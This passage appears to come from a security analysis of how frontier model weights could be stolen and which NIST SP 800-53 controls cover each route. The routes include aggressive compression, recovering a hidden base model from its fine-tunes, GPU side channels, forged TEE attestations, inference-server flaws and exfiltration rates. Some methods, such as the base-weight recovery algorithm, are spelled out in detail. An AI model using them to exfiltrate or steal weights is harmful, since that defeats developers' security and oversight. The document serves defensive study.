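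The model loses little quality at this level, partly because each of its calculations adds up thousands of products and many of the rounding errors cancel. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods achieve high fidelity at up to fourfold compression, and that companies commonly serve models compressed two- or fourfold. A thief may therefore find a compressed copy already on the inference server.

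A thief can compress the weights further than a company would, because the stolen file doesn't have to run until the thief has unpacked and repaired it. Brown and colleagues split the weights into short groups, built a set of typical groups (a codebook), and replaced each group with the number of its closest codebook entry. They then compressed the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. Finally, they rebuilt the full-size weights and trained the model briefly to repair the damage. They tested this on two small Qwen models using MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

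| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The paper claims 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", which is more than these results support. The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits, but that is a 14-fold reduction, short of the claimed range. Its loss on ordinary web text also rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, though the researchers used only 50 million tokens of training to repair it, compared with a billion for the smaller model.

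Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3 70B might withstand 160-fold compression. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not test whether the compressed model still works. Larger models seem easier to compress by that measure. A thief can count on a fourfold reduction. Considerably more may be possible with enough computing power to repair the compressed model, but nobody has shown this for a frontier model. Any reduction shortens the transfer time proportionally.

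Making weights hard to compress is a weak defense so far. Fine-tuning a small model to make its weights less alike made compression only 3 to 10 percent more costly. A watermark that hides the time and origin of a copy in the weights of one layer was more successful. It takes 0.1 seconds to compute and remained readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but it was not tested against a thief trying to remove it.

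### The Mistral leak of January 2024

A quantized copy of a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in early 2024. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that around January 28 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. Users soon suspected the name stood for "Mistral quantized".

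Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the files. They contained a quantized, watermarked version of an older model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and, he said, distributed "quite openly". He did not ask for the files to be taken down, and joked on the download page that the poster might consider attribution.

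The compressed copy still worked well enough to attract a lot of interest. In early tests by users, it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Someone soon published an unquantized version, which cannot have restored the precision lost in rounding but gave others a convenient starting point for fine-tuning.

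### Recovering a hidden base from its fine-tunes

If a developer keeps a base model secret but releases several fine-tunes of it, an outsider may be able to calculate the base model's weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) did this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* for models whose developer had merged each adapter into the base. The attacker has only the merged weights, not the separate weights of the base or the adapters.

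Suppose that each of three fine-tunes changed a single row of a matrix, and a different row each time. For every row, at least two of the three copies would then agree, so the attacker could read off the base. With only two fine-tunes, the attacker would see that two rows differ but couldn't tell which copy had the original. A real adapter changes numbers throughout the matrix, but its changes have low rank. The attacker therefore looks for one shared matrix *W* and a low-rank change *M* for each of the *n* fine-tunes that together fit the data best:

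$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W'_i - (W + M_i) \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } \operatorname{rank}(M_i) \le r$$

The method alternates between estimating the changes and estimating the base:

1. Average the fine-tuned matrices as a first guess at *W*.
2. Subtract the guess from each fine-tune, and use the singular value decomposition to keep only the *r* strongest directions of the difference. The result is an estimate of that fine-tune's adapter.
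3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its fine-tune, and average the results to get a better guess at *W*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The attacker needs no training data and doesn't have to run the model. Horwitz and colleagues recovered Mistral-7B's weights in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. They began with rank-1 estimates of the adapters and raised the rank whenever progress stalled, which made the method faster and more precise. An attacker who doesn't know the adapters' ranks can work them out by comparing pairs of fine-tunes, because the rank of the difference between two fine-tunes is at most the sum of their adapters' ranks.

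| Model | Adapter rank | Fine-tunes used | Typical squared error of one fine-tune | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 16 | 5 | 10^−4.6 | 10^−15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 32 | 5 | 10^−6.9 | 10^−17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned to follow instructions | 64 | 12 | 10^−8.7 | 10^−16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, then tuned on human preferences | 64 | 8 | 10^−9.9 | 10^−22.1 |

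The Stable Diffusion result is the most realistic, because the fine-tunes came from a public marketplace. The researchers made the Mistral fine-tunes themselves, training each on a random 80 percent of the same dataset, so they may not resemble a developer's real products.

The method fails when the rank is too high for the number of fine-tunes. In one test on the image classifier, raising the rank from 16 to 32 without adding fine-tunes increased the error from 10^−13.5 to 10^−4.8, hardly better than that of an untouched fine-tune. The method also does not work on full fine-tunes, whose changes need not have low rank. The fine-tunes must share a base, although the attacker can easily spot one that does not. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defense, and a developer cannot recall models it has already published.

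So far the danger is mostly hypothetical. The researchers knew of no developer that had released a family of foundation models in this form when they wrote the paper. The risk would be more practical if a developer gave each large customer its own merged fine-tune and a thief collected several of them. Each fine-tune is already a working model, so recovery mainly gives the thief the version without safety training. A thief can often remove refusals by retraining anyway, but recovery would matter more if the developer had relied on fine-tuning to suppress dangerous knowledge.

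### Derived files and the catalog

Several controls in the high baseline could protect these files. AC-3 requires an organization to enforce its access permissions. AC-21 requires it to help staff decide what they may share with a partner. The media protection (MP) family covers the marking, storage, transport and wiping of disks and other media. But an organization applies these controls according to how sensitive it considers the information, and it may not have listed a quantized copy in an engineer's test folder as sensitive.

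CM-12, on information location, is the control for making that list. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-12 Information Location*, it requires the organization to document where "organization-defined information" is, which components process and store it, and which users have access, and to record changes of location. CM-12(1) adds automated tools that search for the information by type, according to Open Security Architecture. The moderate and high baselines include both.

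If a developer enters "model weights" in CM-12's blank, a quantized copy is clearly included, because someone could run it. An assessor who found an unrecorded copy would have to report that the developer had not satisfied CM-12. An adapter or a file of differences like BitDelta's is less clearly included, because nobody can run it without the base model. The sensible entry is "model weights and any file derived from them", which removes the doubt. With that entry, SP 800-53 covers the theft of derived files from the developer's own systems.

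These files may be harder to find than to define. A search tool can recognize standard weight files by their format, but a compressed copy may have a different format, size and checksum, and it contains no keywords to search for. A more reliable method is for the software that makes adapters and quantized copies to record each one it creates. A thief will not record a private copy, but has to read the full weights to make one. AC-3 and least privilege (AC-6) restrict who can read them.

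The remaining gap is in how organizations rate derived files, and a rule could close it without a new control. A derived file should take the rating of its base model until a responsible official lowers it. The US government has long had a similar rule for classified documents, which requires anyone who paraphrases one to carry over its markings. AC-16, which attaches security labels to information, could help software apply the rule automatically, but no baseline includes it. An overlay could state the rule and specify the entry for CM-12.

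The rule should instead give an adapter the higher of its base model's rating and its training data's rating. Otherwise, a valuable adapter built on a public base would inherit the base's rating and be left unprotected. The official also needs the power to lower ratings. Without it, a small model that a company distilled for use on phones would keep the rating of its frontier teacher forever.

Releasing several fine-tunes of a hidden base calls for an extra check, because fine-tunes that are harmless alone may together expose the base. AC-21 has staff compare a partner's permissions with the restrictions on the information, but does not require them to consider what other partners already have. An overlay could require staff to count earlier releases and consider the adapters' ranks. A separate control seems excessive because nobody is known to have used this attack against a real secret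 model.

None of these measures would have secured the copy that Mistral's customer held. AC-21 applied to the decision to share it, but the leak happened on the customer's side, outside Mistral's system boundary. A contract could forbid the customer to share the files, and a watermark could help trace them. To avoid giving the customer the files, Mistral would have had to run the model itself and offer access only through an API.

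## Leakage of weights from accelerator memory

Encrypting the weights in storage and on the network does not protect them inside the accelerator, which needs them unencrypted. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for a large language model. While a model is in service, its weights may stay unencrypted in an accelerator for weeks. Researchers have tried to extract them by running a second program on the same chip, holding a probe near it, and tampering with the computer around it.

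### Data left behind on a shared GPU

A GPU contains many compute units, each with a small, fast scratch space called local memory, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes. A program copies numbers there from the GPU's main memory when it will use them repeatedly. When the program ends, the next one gets the same space, which still holds the old numbers unless something has wiped them.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, tested 11 devices from seven vendors for this flaw on behalf of the security company Trail of Bits. They found it in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google later found it in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices did not have it, and the two Intel GPUs tested returned only zeros. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU while the victim is using it.

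In the main demonstration, the victim ran an open chatbot with 7 billion weights on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card. The attacker's program collected about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran, or 181 megabytes over one query. The researchers estimate that around 80 megabytes of weights pass through local memory during one run of the model. That is less than 2 percent of the model, even in the compressed form they used. An attacker can't rebuild the model from this data but can use it to identify which public model the victim is running, and then download that model.

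Sorensen and Khlaaf then reconstructed the chatbot's response. This required both inputs to the model's last layer, the matrix *W* and the hidden state. In this model *W* took up 128 megabytes, too much to steal, but the attacker already had it from the download. The hidden state took up 4 kilobytes and fitted entirely into local memory. Multiplying the two gave the attacker the next token, and repeating this gave most of the response. A few tokens were missing or duplicated, and some were replaced by related words, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned similar companies.

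The researchers made the attack somewhat easier by replacing part of the chatbot's software with their own, more efficient multiplication code, which kept the whole hidden state in local memory. They say a more complicated method would work on the original. A secret model is a harder target, because the attacker can't download *W* to complete the calculation. Watching more queries may not reveal many more weights, since the GPU probably finishes each layer with the same pieces of the weights every time.

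The fix is to wipe local memory after each program, before another can start. Some AMD drivers already wiped it, but as a separate step, so an attacker's program could run before the wipe. Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices, and Imagination updated its software in December 2023. AMD was still investigating fixes in February 2024. Users can also make their own GPU programs wipe the memory, although the code they would need to change is often in libraries they didn't write. A simpler precaution is not to share the GPU. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that exposed this flaw, but could not confirm it.

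### Newer attacks between tenants

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a more serious attack on a shared GPU. It uses Rowhammer, a fault in which repeatedly reading some rows of memory cells flips bits in neighboring rows. Earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs flipped bits in a model's weights to make it less accurate. The new attack flips bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. An ordinary program can then read and change other programs' GPU memory.

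The University of Toronto researchers used this access to steal cryptographic keys. They then took full control of the host computer, even with the usual hardware protection against misbehaving devices switched on. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that the researchers told NVIDIA in November 2025, and that NVIDIA said it might update its existing Rowhammer advisory. Google paid them a bug bounty.

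The attack in *GPUBreach* is a greater threat to weights than LeftoverLocals because the attacker can access a victim's GPU memory directly instead of collecting leftover data. However, the paper demonstrates the attack on GDDR memory, which is common in desktop and workstation cards. The accelerators that run frontier models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor.

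Data-center accelerators also leak information, though the leaks found so far are less damaging. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one accelerator into isolated partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (2026) examines this feature on the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The partitions share hardware that counts memory accesses, and a spy in one partition could use it to infer what another customer was running. Two cooperating programs could also use it to pass messages between partitions. The spying attack reveals a neighbor's activity but not the contents of its memory, so it doesn't steal weights by itself. A thief whose program could already read the weights could try to get them out through the message channel.

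### Weights in electromagnetic signals

A chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals when its transistors switch, and the signals depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these signals to recover weights from two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They removed the cooling plate, placed a probe between components beside the chip, and recorded the signal while a neural network processed inputs they knew.

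The attack works because the chip can't add up a long weighted sum in one go. It keeps a running total, and in the simplest case each step adds one weight *w* multiplied by one input *x*:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

The attacker knows the input and, starting from zero, the previous total, so the only unknown is the weight. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has 35,330 possible values. For each possible value *g*, the attacker works out what the new total would have been in every recorded run, and counts the bits that would have changed when it replaced the old one. Going from 0101 to 0110 changes two bits, for example, while going from 0101 to 1010 changes four and should give a stronger signal. The attacker then calculates the correlation between these predicted bit counts, $b_g$, and the measured signal, *m*:

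$$r(g) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(b_g, m)}{\sigma_{b_g}\,\sigma_m}$$

With enough recordings, the noise averages out and the true weight gets the highest correlation. The attacker can then calculate the new total and move on to the next weight.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 128 | 1,024 |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Weights and biases recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
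| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Horvath and colleagues judge accuracy by where the correct value ranks among all the candidates, and it reaches first place in the results they plot. They recovered values from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights, on one board and from its first layer on the other. They had filled the network with random weights instead of trained ones. They lacked the computing resources to recover the whole model, though they believe a well-funded company or government could do it.

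The method is much less practical against a frontier model. At six minutes per weight, one graphics card would need about 800,000 years to recover 70 billion weights, and 800,000 cards would need about a year. An attacker with that many cards could train a good model instead. The method also gets harder with 8-bit weights, because beyond the first layer the chip usually adds four products at a time, so the attacker must test 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Carefully chosen inputs can cancel three of the four products, but the researchers have only shown this on a network with a single layer.

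Data-center hardware is another obstacle. A GPU's processor cores are grouped into blocks called streaming multiprocessors. The two Jetson boards have one and eight of these, whereas NVIDIA's H100 data-center accelerator has 132. A large model also runs on several chips at once. Horvath and colleagues suggest using several probes in parallel, which would raise the cost. The spy would have to open a working server, interfere with its cooling and leave probes inside for days. In response to the attack, NVIDIA advised following its guidelines on preventing physical access.

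*Kraken* (2026) improves on these methods and makes the earlier results somewhat less reassuring. It reports that signals from an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, leaked information at a distance while the card ran a language model. Detecting a leak is still far short of recovering weights through it. *Kraken* also notes that an attacker who knows the base model needs only the weights that fine-tuning changed. If the Jetson method worked at the same speed on the 3 million weights of a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a thousand graphics cards could calculate them in under two weeks. A valuable adapter on a public base model is therefore a more realistic target than a frontier model.

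Some doubt that these attacks will scale. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from a chip's power consumption, a closely related method, is harder than people think. Both methods come from attacks on encryption devices, where the secret is a key of perhaps 16 or 32 bytes. A model has billions of weights, and the attacker needs a large share of them.

### What confidential computing encrypts

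Whoever administers a computer can normally read everything in its memory. A developer that rents accelerators therefore has to trust the cloud provider's staff with its weights. Confidential computing is meant to remove that need. The CPU runs the customer's software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the chip encrypts and that the machine's own operating system can't read. NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs in 2023 with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell.

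The owner of the weights also needs to know that the protection is on. The hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it runs. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and, if everything matches, sends the key that decrypts the weights. A machine without the protection should not be able to produce a valid attestation.

| Where the weights are | Hopper | Blackwell |
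|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connection between CPU and GPU (PCIe) | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connection between GPUs (NVLink) | Sources disagree | Encrypted |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Plaintext, with access control | Sources disagree |
| Circuits that do the multiplication | Plaintext | Plaintext |

Papers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, which matters because the weights spend most of their time there. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the H100's memory as unprotected and predicts that Blackwell will encrypt its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. But *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory as an extra defense, says that both generations keep them there in plaintext. It says that the hardware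 controls which programs may read the memory, and that encryption would slow every access too much.

An outsider can't easily determine whether data in HBM is encrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, notes that the company leaves many technical details undefined and most components closed. The researchers had to piece together how the system works before they could examine it. A developer should probably assume the data is in plaintext unless NVIDIA clearly confirms in writing that it is encrypted. The difficulty of physical access reduces the risk from plaintext HBM, though, because a thief can't unplug it like an ordinary memory module and would have to get inside the chip package.

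Confidential computing slows inference only slightly, so speed is now a weak reason to leave it off. *Confidential LLM Inference* attributes most of the slowdown on the H100 to a short delay whenever a GPU program starts and to moving data between the CPU and the GPU, which involves encrypting it and passing it through an intermediate buffer. The weights move to the GPU only once, when the model loads, and prompts and answers are small by comparison. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* reports a slowdown below 10% for most language-model requests. On Blackwell, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* finds that changes to software and settings remove most of the slowdown and make confidential inference nearly as fast as ordinary inference.

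### TEE.fail and forged attestations

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, a paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a small security company, showed that a hobbyist could defeat this protection. The researchers built a device that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard and records the traffic between memory and CPU. The setup cost under $1,000, using parts from secondhand marketplaces, whereas an earlier team had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

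The attacker must be able to open the server and control its operating system. A remote hacker therefore can't carry out the attack, but the machine's operator could, and confidential computing is supposed to keep the operator out. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

The weakness lies in how the CPU encrypts its memory. Intel's processors use a scheme called AES-XTS, which turns a 16-byte block of data *P* at address *a* into the ciphertext

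$$C = E_K(P \oplus T_a) \oplus T_a$$

where $E_K$ is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and $T_a$ is a secret value that depends only on the address. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can't decrypt a block directly, but can record the ciphertexts of known values and recognize them when they come up again.

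Chuang and colleagues used this against the Intel software that certifies a machine's attestations. To sign, the software looks up entries in a small table according to the digits of a secret number. The device recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the software filled the table. Matching later reads against that list revealed the signing key from a single signature.

The same trick would not work directly on weights, because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights and there are far too many possible blocks to list. Less direct methods may still work. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertexts.

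With a stolen signing key, an attacker can forge an Intel attestation for any computer. The researchers could also present a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, without breaking into the GPU or reading its memory. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, which passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection. A developer relying on the same checks could send the decryption key for its weights to a machine whose operator can read them.

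Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement says that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says the same about its own processors, which the researchers also attacked, and plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change the encryption in existing CPUs.

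This position is reasonable if the servers are in a guarded building and the customer trusts the operator. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use the technology so that they don't have to trust the operator. The attack is therefore a modest concern for a developer renting from a large cloud company, where a rogue technician would also have to take over the operating system. It would be a serious concern for a developer that placed its weights with an unfamiliar provider because the attestation appeared valid.

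Besides checking the attestation's signature, owners can protect themselves by requiring proof that a machine is in a known, secure data center, or by accepting attestations only from individual CPUs on an approved list. Several blockchain projects that rely on TEEs are introducing these checks.

### Verdicts on the memory attacks

| Attack | Nearest control | In the high baseline? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
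| Reading leftovers in local memory (LeftoverLocals) | SC-4, information in shared system resources | Yes | Covered |
| Reading another tenant's GPU memory (GPUBreach) | SC-4 | Yes | Covered |
| Inferring another tenant's activity (PAGE404) | SC-31, covert channel analysis | No | Unselected control |
| Measuring electromagnetic signals (BarraCUDA) | PE-19, information leakage | No | Unselected control |
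| Reading weights as the machine's administrator | SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | No | Unselected control |
| Obtaining weights with a forged attestation (TEE.fail) | IA-3(4), device attestation | No | Missing control |

SC-4 fits LeftoverLocals almost exactly. It requires organizations to prevent "unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources". myctrl.tools' *SC-4 Information In Shared System Resources* explains that one user's information must not be available to the next user of the same resource. An assessor who ran the published test program and saw another customer's data would have to fail the system. Both the moderate and high baselines include SC-4.

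The discussion also lists exceptions, which csf.tools' *SC-4* reproduces. One is information remanence, meaning traces of data that someone has nominally deleted. The data left in local memory does not fit this exception, though a vendor might argue otherwise, because nobody had deleted it, even nominally. The GPU reallocated the memory without clearing it, which is the situation the control describes. SC-4 also exempts components with a single user, but the attack does not apply to them.

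GPUBreach is a more serious violation of the same requirement, and the high baseline also requires processes to be isolated from each other (SC-39). Complying may be difficult if the manufacturer has no patch, but an operator can always give each customer a whole GPU. SC-4 does not cover PAGE404 because the control expressly excludes covert channels. SC-31 requires an organization to look for these channels and estimate how much data they can carry, but it is not in any baseline.

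PE-19 requires protection against information leaking through electromagnetic signals, as in BarraCUDA, but NIST includes it in none of the baselines. The omission matters less in a data center, because a probe has to be within millimeters of the chip and the high baseline already restricts who may enter the building (PE-3) and who may reach the machines inside (PE-3(1)). PE-19 would become important if attacks from a distance improved. It also doesn't cover measuring a chip's power consumption through its cables, because its wording is limited to electromagnetic signals.

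Physical access controls also help against TEE.fail when a developer runs its own data center. A system would fail an assessment if any visitor could open its servers. However, these controls do not stop an authorized technician, and on rented machines they are run by the provider, whom the developer may not trust.

### Protection of weights in use

SC-49, SC-50 and SC-51 are the controls closest to confidential computing, and no baseline includes any of them. SC-49 requires hardware to enforce the separation between "security domains" that the organization names. SC-50 requires software to enforce it. Software on an ordinary cloud server already does this when it keeps customers apart, but it doesn't protect them from its own administrator. SC-51, "hardware-based protection", protects firmware from changes but does not keep weights secret.

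Whether SC-49 requires confidential computing depends on which security domains the developer names in it. A server whose administrators can read the weights fails the assessment if the developer names the model and the host's administrators as separate domains, but it may pass if the developer names two groups of customers instead. Separating the model from the administrators is the sensible choice for a system that holds frontier weights, so SC-49 counts as a suitable control that the high baseline omits. An overlay could add SC-49 and specify those domains.

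Even with that entry, SC-49 does not require memory encryption or any check before the weights are loaded. IA-3(4) lets an organization identify a device by its attestation, but the forged attestations in TEE.fail would satisfy it. The gap in protecting data in use therefore exists partly because an available control is not selected and partly because a needed control does not exist.

NIST could fill the gap with a new control: "Process [organization-defined information] only on components that keep it encrypted in memory outside the processor package and inaccessible to [organization-defined administrators]. Release decryption keys only after verifying each component's attestation, identity and physical location." An assessor could test the control by logging in as an administrator and trying to read the weights, then requesting the key with a valid attestation from another machine. The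 second test would have exposed the weakness that TEE.fail exploited.

The wording requires encryption outside the processor package because developers can already buy hardware that does this. Requiring it for HBM as well would depend on what NVIDIA's chips do, which is unclear from published accounts. Developers also can't repair Intel's memory encryption or inspect NVIDIA's closed components. A developer that doesn't trust them has to keep the weights on machines it guards itself.

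## Attacks on inference servers and limits on outgoing data

Even when a developer guards its machines, its inference server has to accept requests from strangers while holding the decrypted weights. A flaw in the server's code can therefore expose the weights to an attacker without the attacker breaking any encryption or entering the building. In 2025, two security companies reported such flaws in widely used serving software. Operators could fix most of them by updating, but updates do not fix flaws that nobody has reported yet. Developers therefore also need to limit how much data an intruder can send out, which is unusually practical for weights because they are so large.

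### Why inference servers are exposed

Security engineers normally keep a valuable secret away from any program that reads input from strangers, as when a bank stores its master keys on a machine that no customer contacts. A provider can't isolate its model weights this way, because the inference server needs them for every answer. An attacker who takes over the server's software can therefore read the weights. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it has a flaw, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in the program is already inside the protected area.

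Inference server software is also complicated. Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, runs models built with PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks, and uses a separate component, called a backend, for each. Several backends depend on the one for Python, so an operator may run the Python backend without having chosen it. Other serving software splits a large model across processes or machines that send each other messages, which gives an attacker another way in besides customers' requests.

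Inference server software changes quickly because its developers compete on speed. They often reuse one another's components, which spreads any flaws in those components.

### The Triton flaws of August 2025

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on August 4, 2025, describes three flaws in Triton's Python backend. An error message revealed a private internal detail, and another feature accepted requests it should have refused. Together, the flaws could let an attacker without an account take complete control of the server. Wiz lists model theft first among the consequences. The attacker could also read users' data, change the model's answers, or move on to other machines in the network.

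The industry rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 on a scale called CVSS. The Hacker News (2025) gives scores of 8.1 and 7.5 for the first two flaws, and BeyondMachines gives 5.9 for the third. Each score rates one flaw alone, so the scores understate what an attacker could do with the whole chain. NVIDIA fixed other Triton flaws at the same time, including two rated 9.8 and one rated 9.1, according to an advisory circulated by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial center.

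Wiz told NVIDIA about the chain on May 15. NVIDIA replied the next day and released the fix, Triton version 25.07, on August 4, 81 days after the report. On August 6, CISA recorded no exploitation of the main flaw but rated its potential technical impact as "total", according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). CISA made this assessment only two days after the fix, so it is weak evidence about later attacks. Wiz did not report any thefts.

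Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a later Triton flaw, from a hacking contest, that an attacker could also exploit without logging in. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists another in the Python backend that could let an attacker run code remotely. NVIDIA fixed the Python backend flaw in version 25.08, so an operator who had installed 25.07 in August was out of date by September. NVIDIA was still issuing security fixes for Triton a year later, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026).

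### Unsafe message handling in several frameworks

In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that several serving frameworks used pickle to load messages from network connections without checking who had sent them. Pickle is a Python format that turns a program's objects into bytes and back again, and loading a pickled message can run code that the sender put in it. This is acceptable between trusted parts of one program, but in these frameworks, anyone who could reach such a connection could potentially run their own code on the server.

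| Software | Developer | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | 6.3 or 9.3 | October 2024, safer message format |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Critical | May 2025, newer engine made the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | 9.3 | May 2025, messages authenticated with a secret key |
| Max Server | Modular | Critical | June 2025, safer message format |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Unscored | Incomplete in November 2025 |
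| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft (research software) | Unscored | None by November 2025 |

The Hacker News (2025) reports the two scores for Meta's flaw, and the wide gap between them is a reason not to rely on the score alone when deciding what to fix first. Cyberwarzone gives 0.18.2 as the fixed version of TensorRT-LLM.

Oligo traced the mistake to copied code. A note at the top of SGLang's vulnerable file says it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular took code from both projects. Each project had to fix its own copy. The fixes for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM came seven months after Meta's, and SGLang's was still incomplete after thirteen months. SGLang lists xAI among its users, so the problem extended beyond hobbyists, although a company can use SGLang without giving outsiders access to SGLang's internal messages.

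The researchers demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report a real theft of weights. They also found thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly on working inference servers. Many other programs use this messaging library, so the figure is not a count of vulnerable servers. Oligo and Wiz sell protection against such attacks and benefit from alarming reports, but fixes from NVIDIA, Meta and others confirm that most of these flaws were real.

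### Patching, scanning and boundary protection

The high baseline covers both disclosures through SI-2 (flaw remediation), RA-5 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning) and SC-7 (boundary protection). SI-2 requires an organization to correct flaws and install security updates within a period it sets. RA-5 requires it to scan its systems for known vulnerabilities. An assessor who found an old version of Triton still running after that period would have to fail the system.

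SC-7 is especially useful against the message-handling flaws, because outsiders have no reason to access the connections between a server's own processes. SC-7(5), which is in the moderate and high baselines, requires organizations to block all traffic they have not approved. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* notes that this rule applies to inbound and outbound traffic. The open connections that Oligo found on working inference servers would violate the rule.

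Attacks on Triton's flaws are harder to block at the boundary because customers' requests have to get through. The discussion of SC-7, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-7*, gives the example of restricting outside web traffic to designated web servers. A provider can do this by putting Triton behind a gateway that checks customers' keys and passes on only ordinary requests. An attacker would then need an account and a request that looked ordinary enough to pass.

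These controls depend on how quickly the organization acts and on what it knows. SI-2 lets the organization choose its deadline for updates, and 90 days would be far too long for a server that holds frontier weights. SI-2(3), which adds benchmarks for how fast an organization corrects flaws, is not in any baseline. Scanners mostly look for flaws with a number in the public CVE list. The remaining problems in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no such number, so an operator who relied on a scanner would probably have missed them. SC-7(5) would still have kept outsiders away from the affected connections.

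NIST's 2025 release added an enhancement on root cause analysis, SI-2(7), but it probably wouldn't have helped with flaws in copied code. As NIST describes it, the enhancement requires an organization to review why a software update caused a problem or failed. The organization does not have to check whether a flaw in one product also exists in another.

During the 81 days before NVIDIA released the Triton fix, an attacker who had found the same flaws could have used them against servers whose owners fully complied with SI-2 and RA-5. The outcome would then have depended on how much data the attacker could get out.

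### How long the weights take to leave

The time needed to copy a model out is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. For *N* weights stored at *b* bits each and a rate of *r* bytes per second, the time in seconds is

$$T = \frac{N b}{8 r}$$

One trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. At one gigabyte per second, a realistic speed for a data center connection, an attacker could copy them out in about 17 minutes. Few security teams could notice an alarm, understand it and cut the connection in that time. With a limit on outgoing data of 100 gigabytes a day, the same transfer would take ten days.

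| Stolen file | Size | At 1 GB per second | At 100 GB per day | At 10 GB per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 17 minutes | 10 days | 100 days |
| 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 2.3 minutes | 1.4 days | 14 days |
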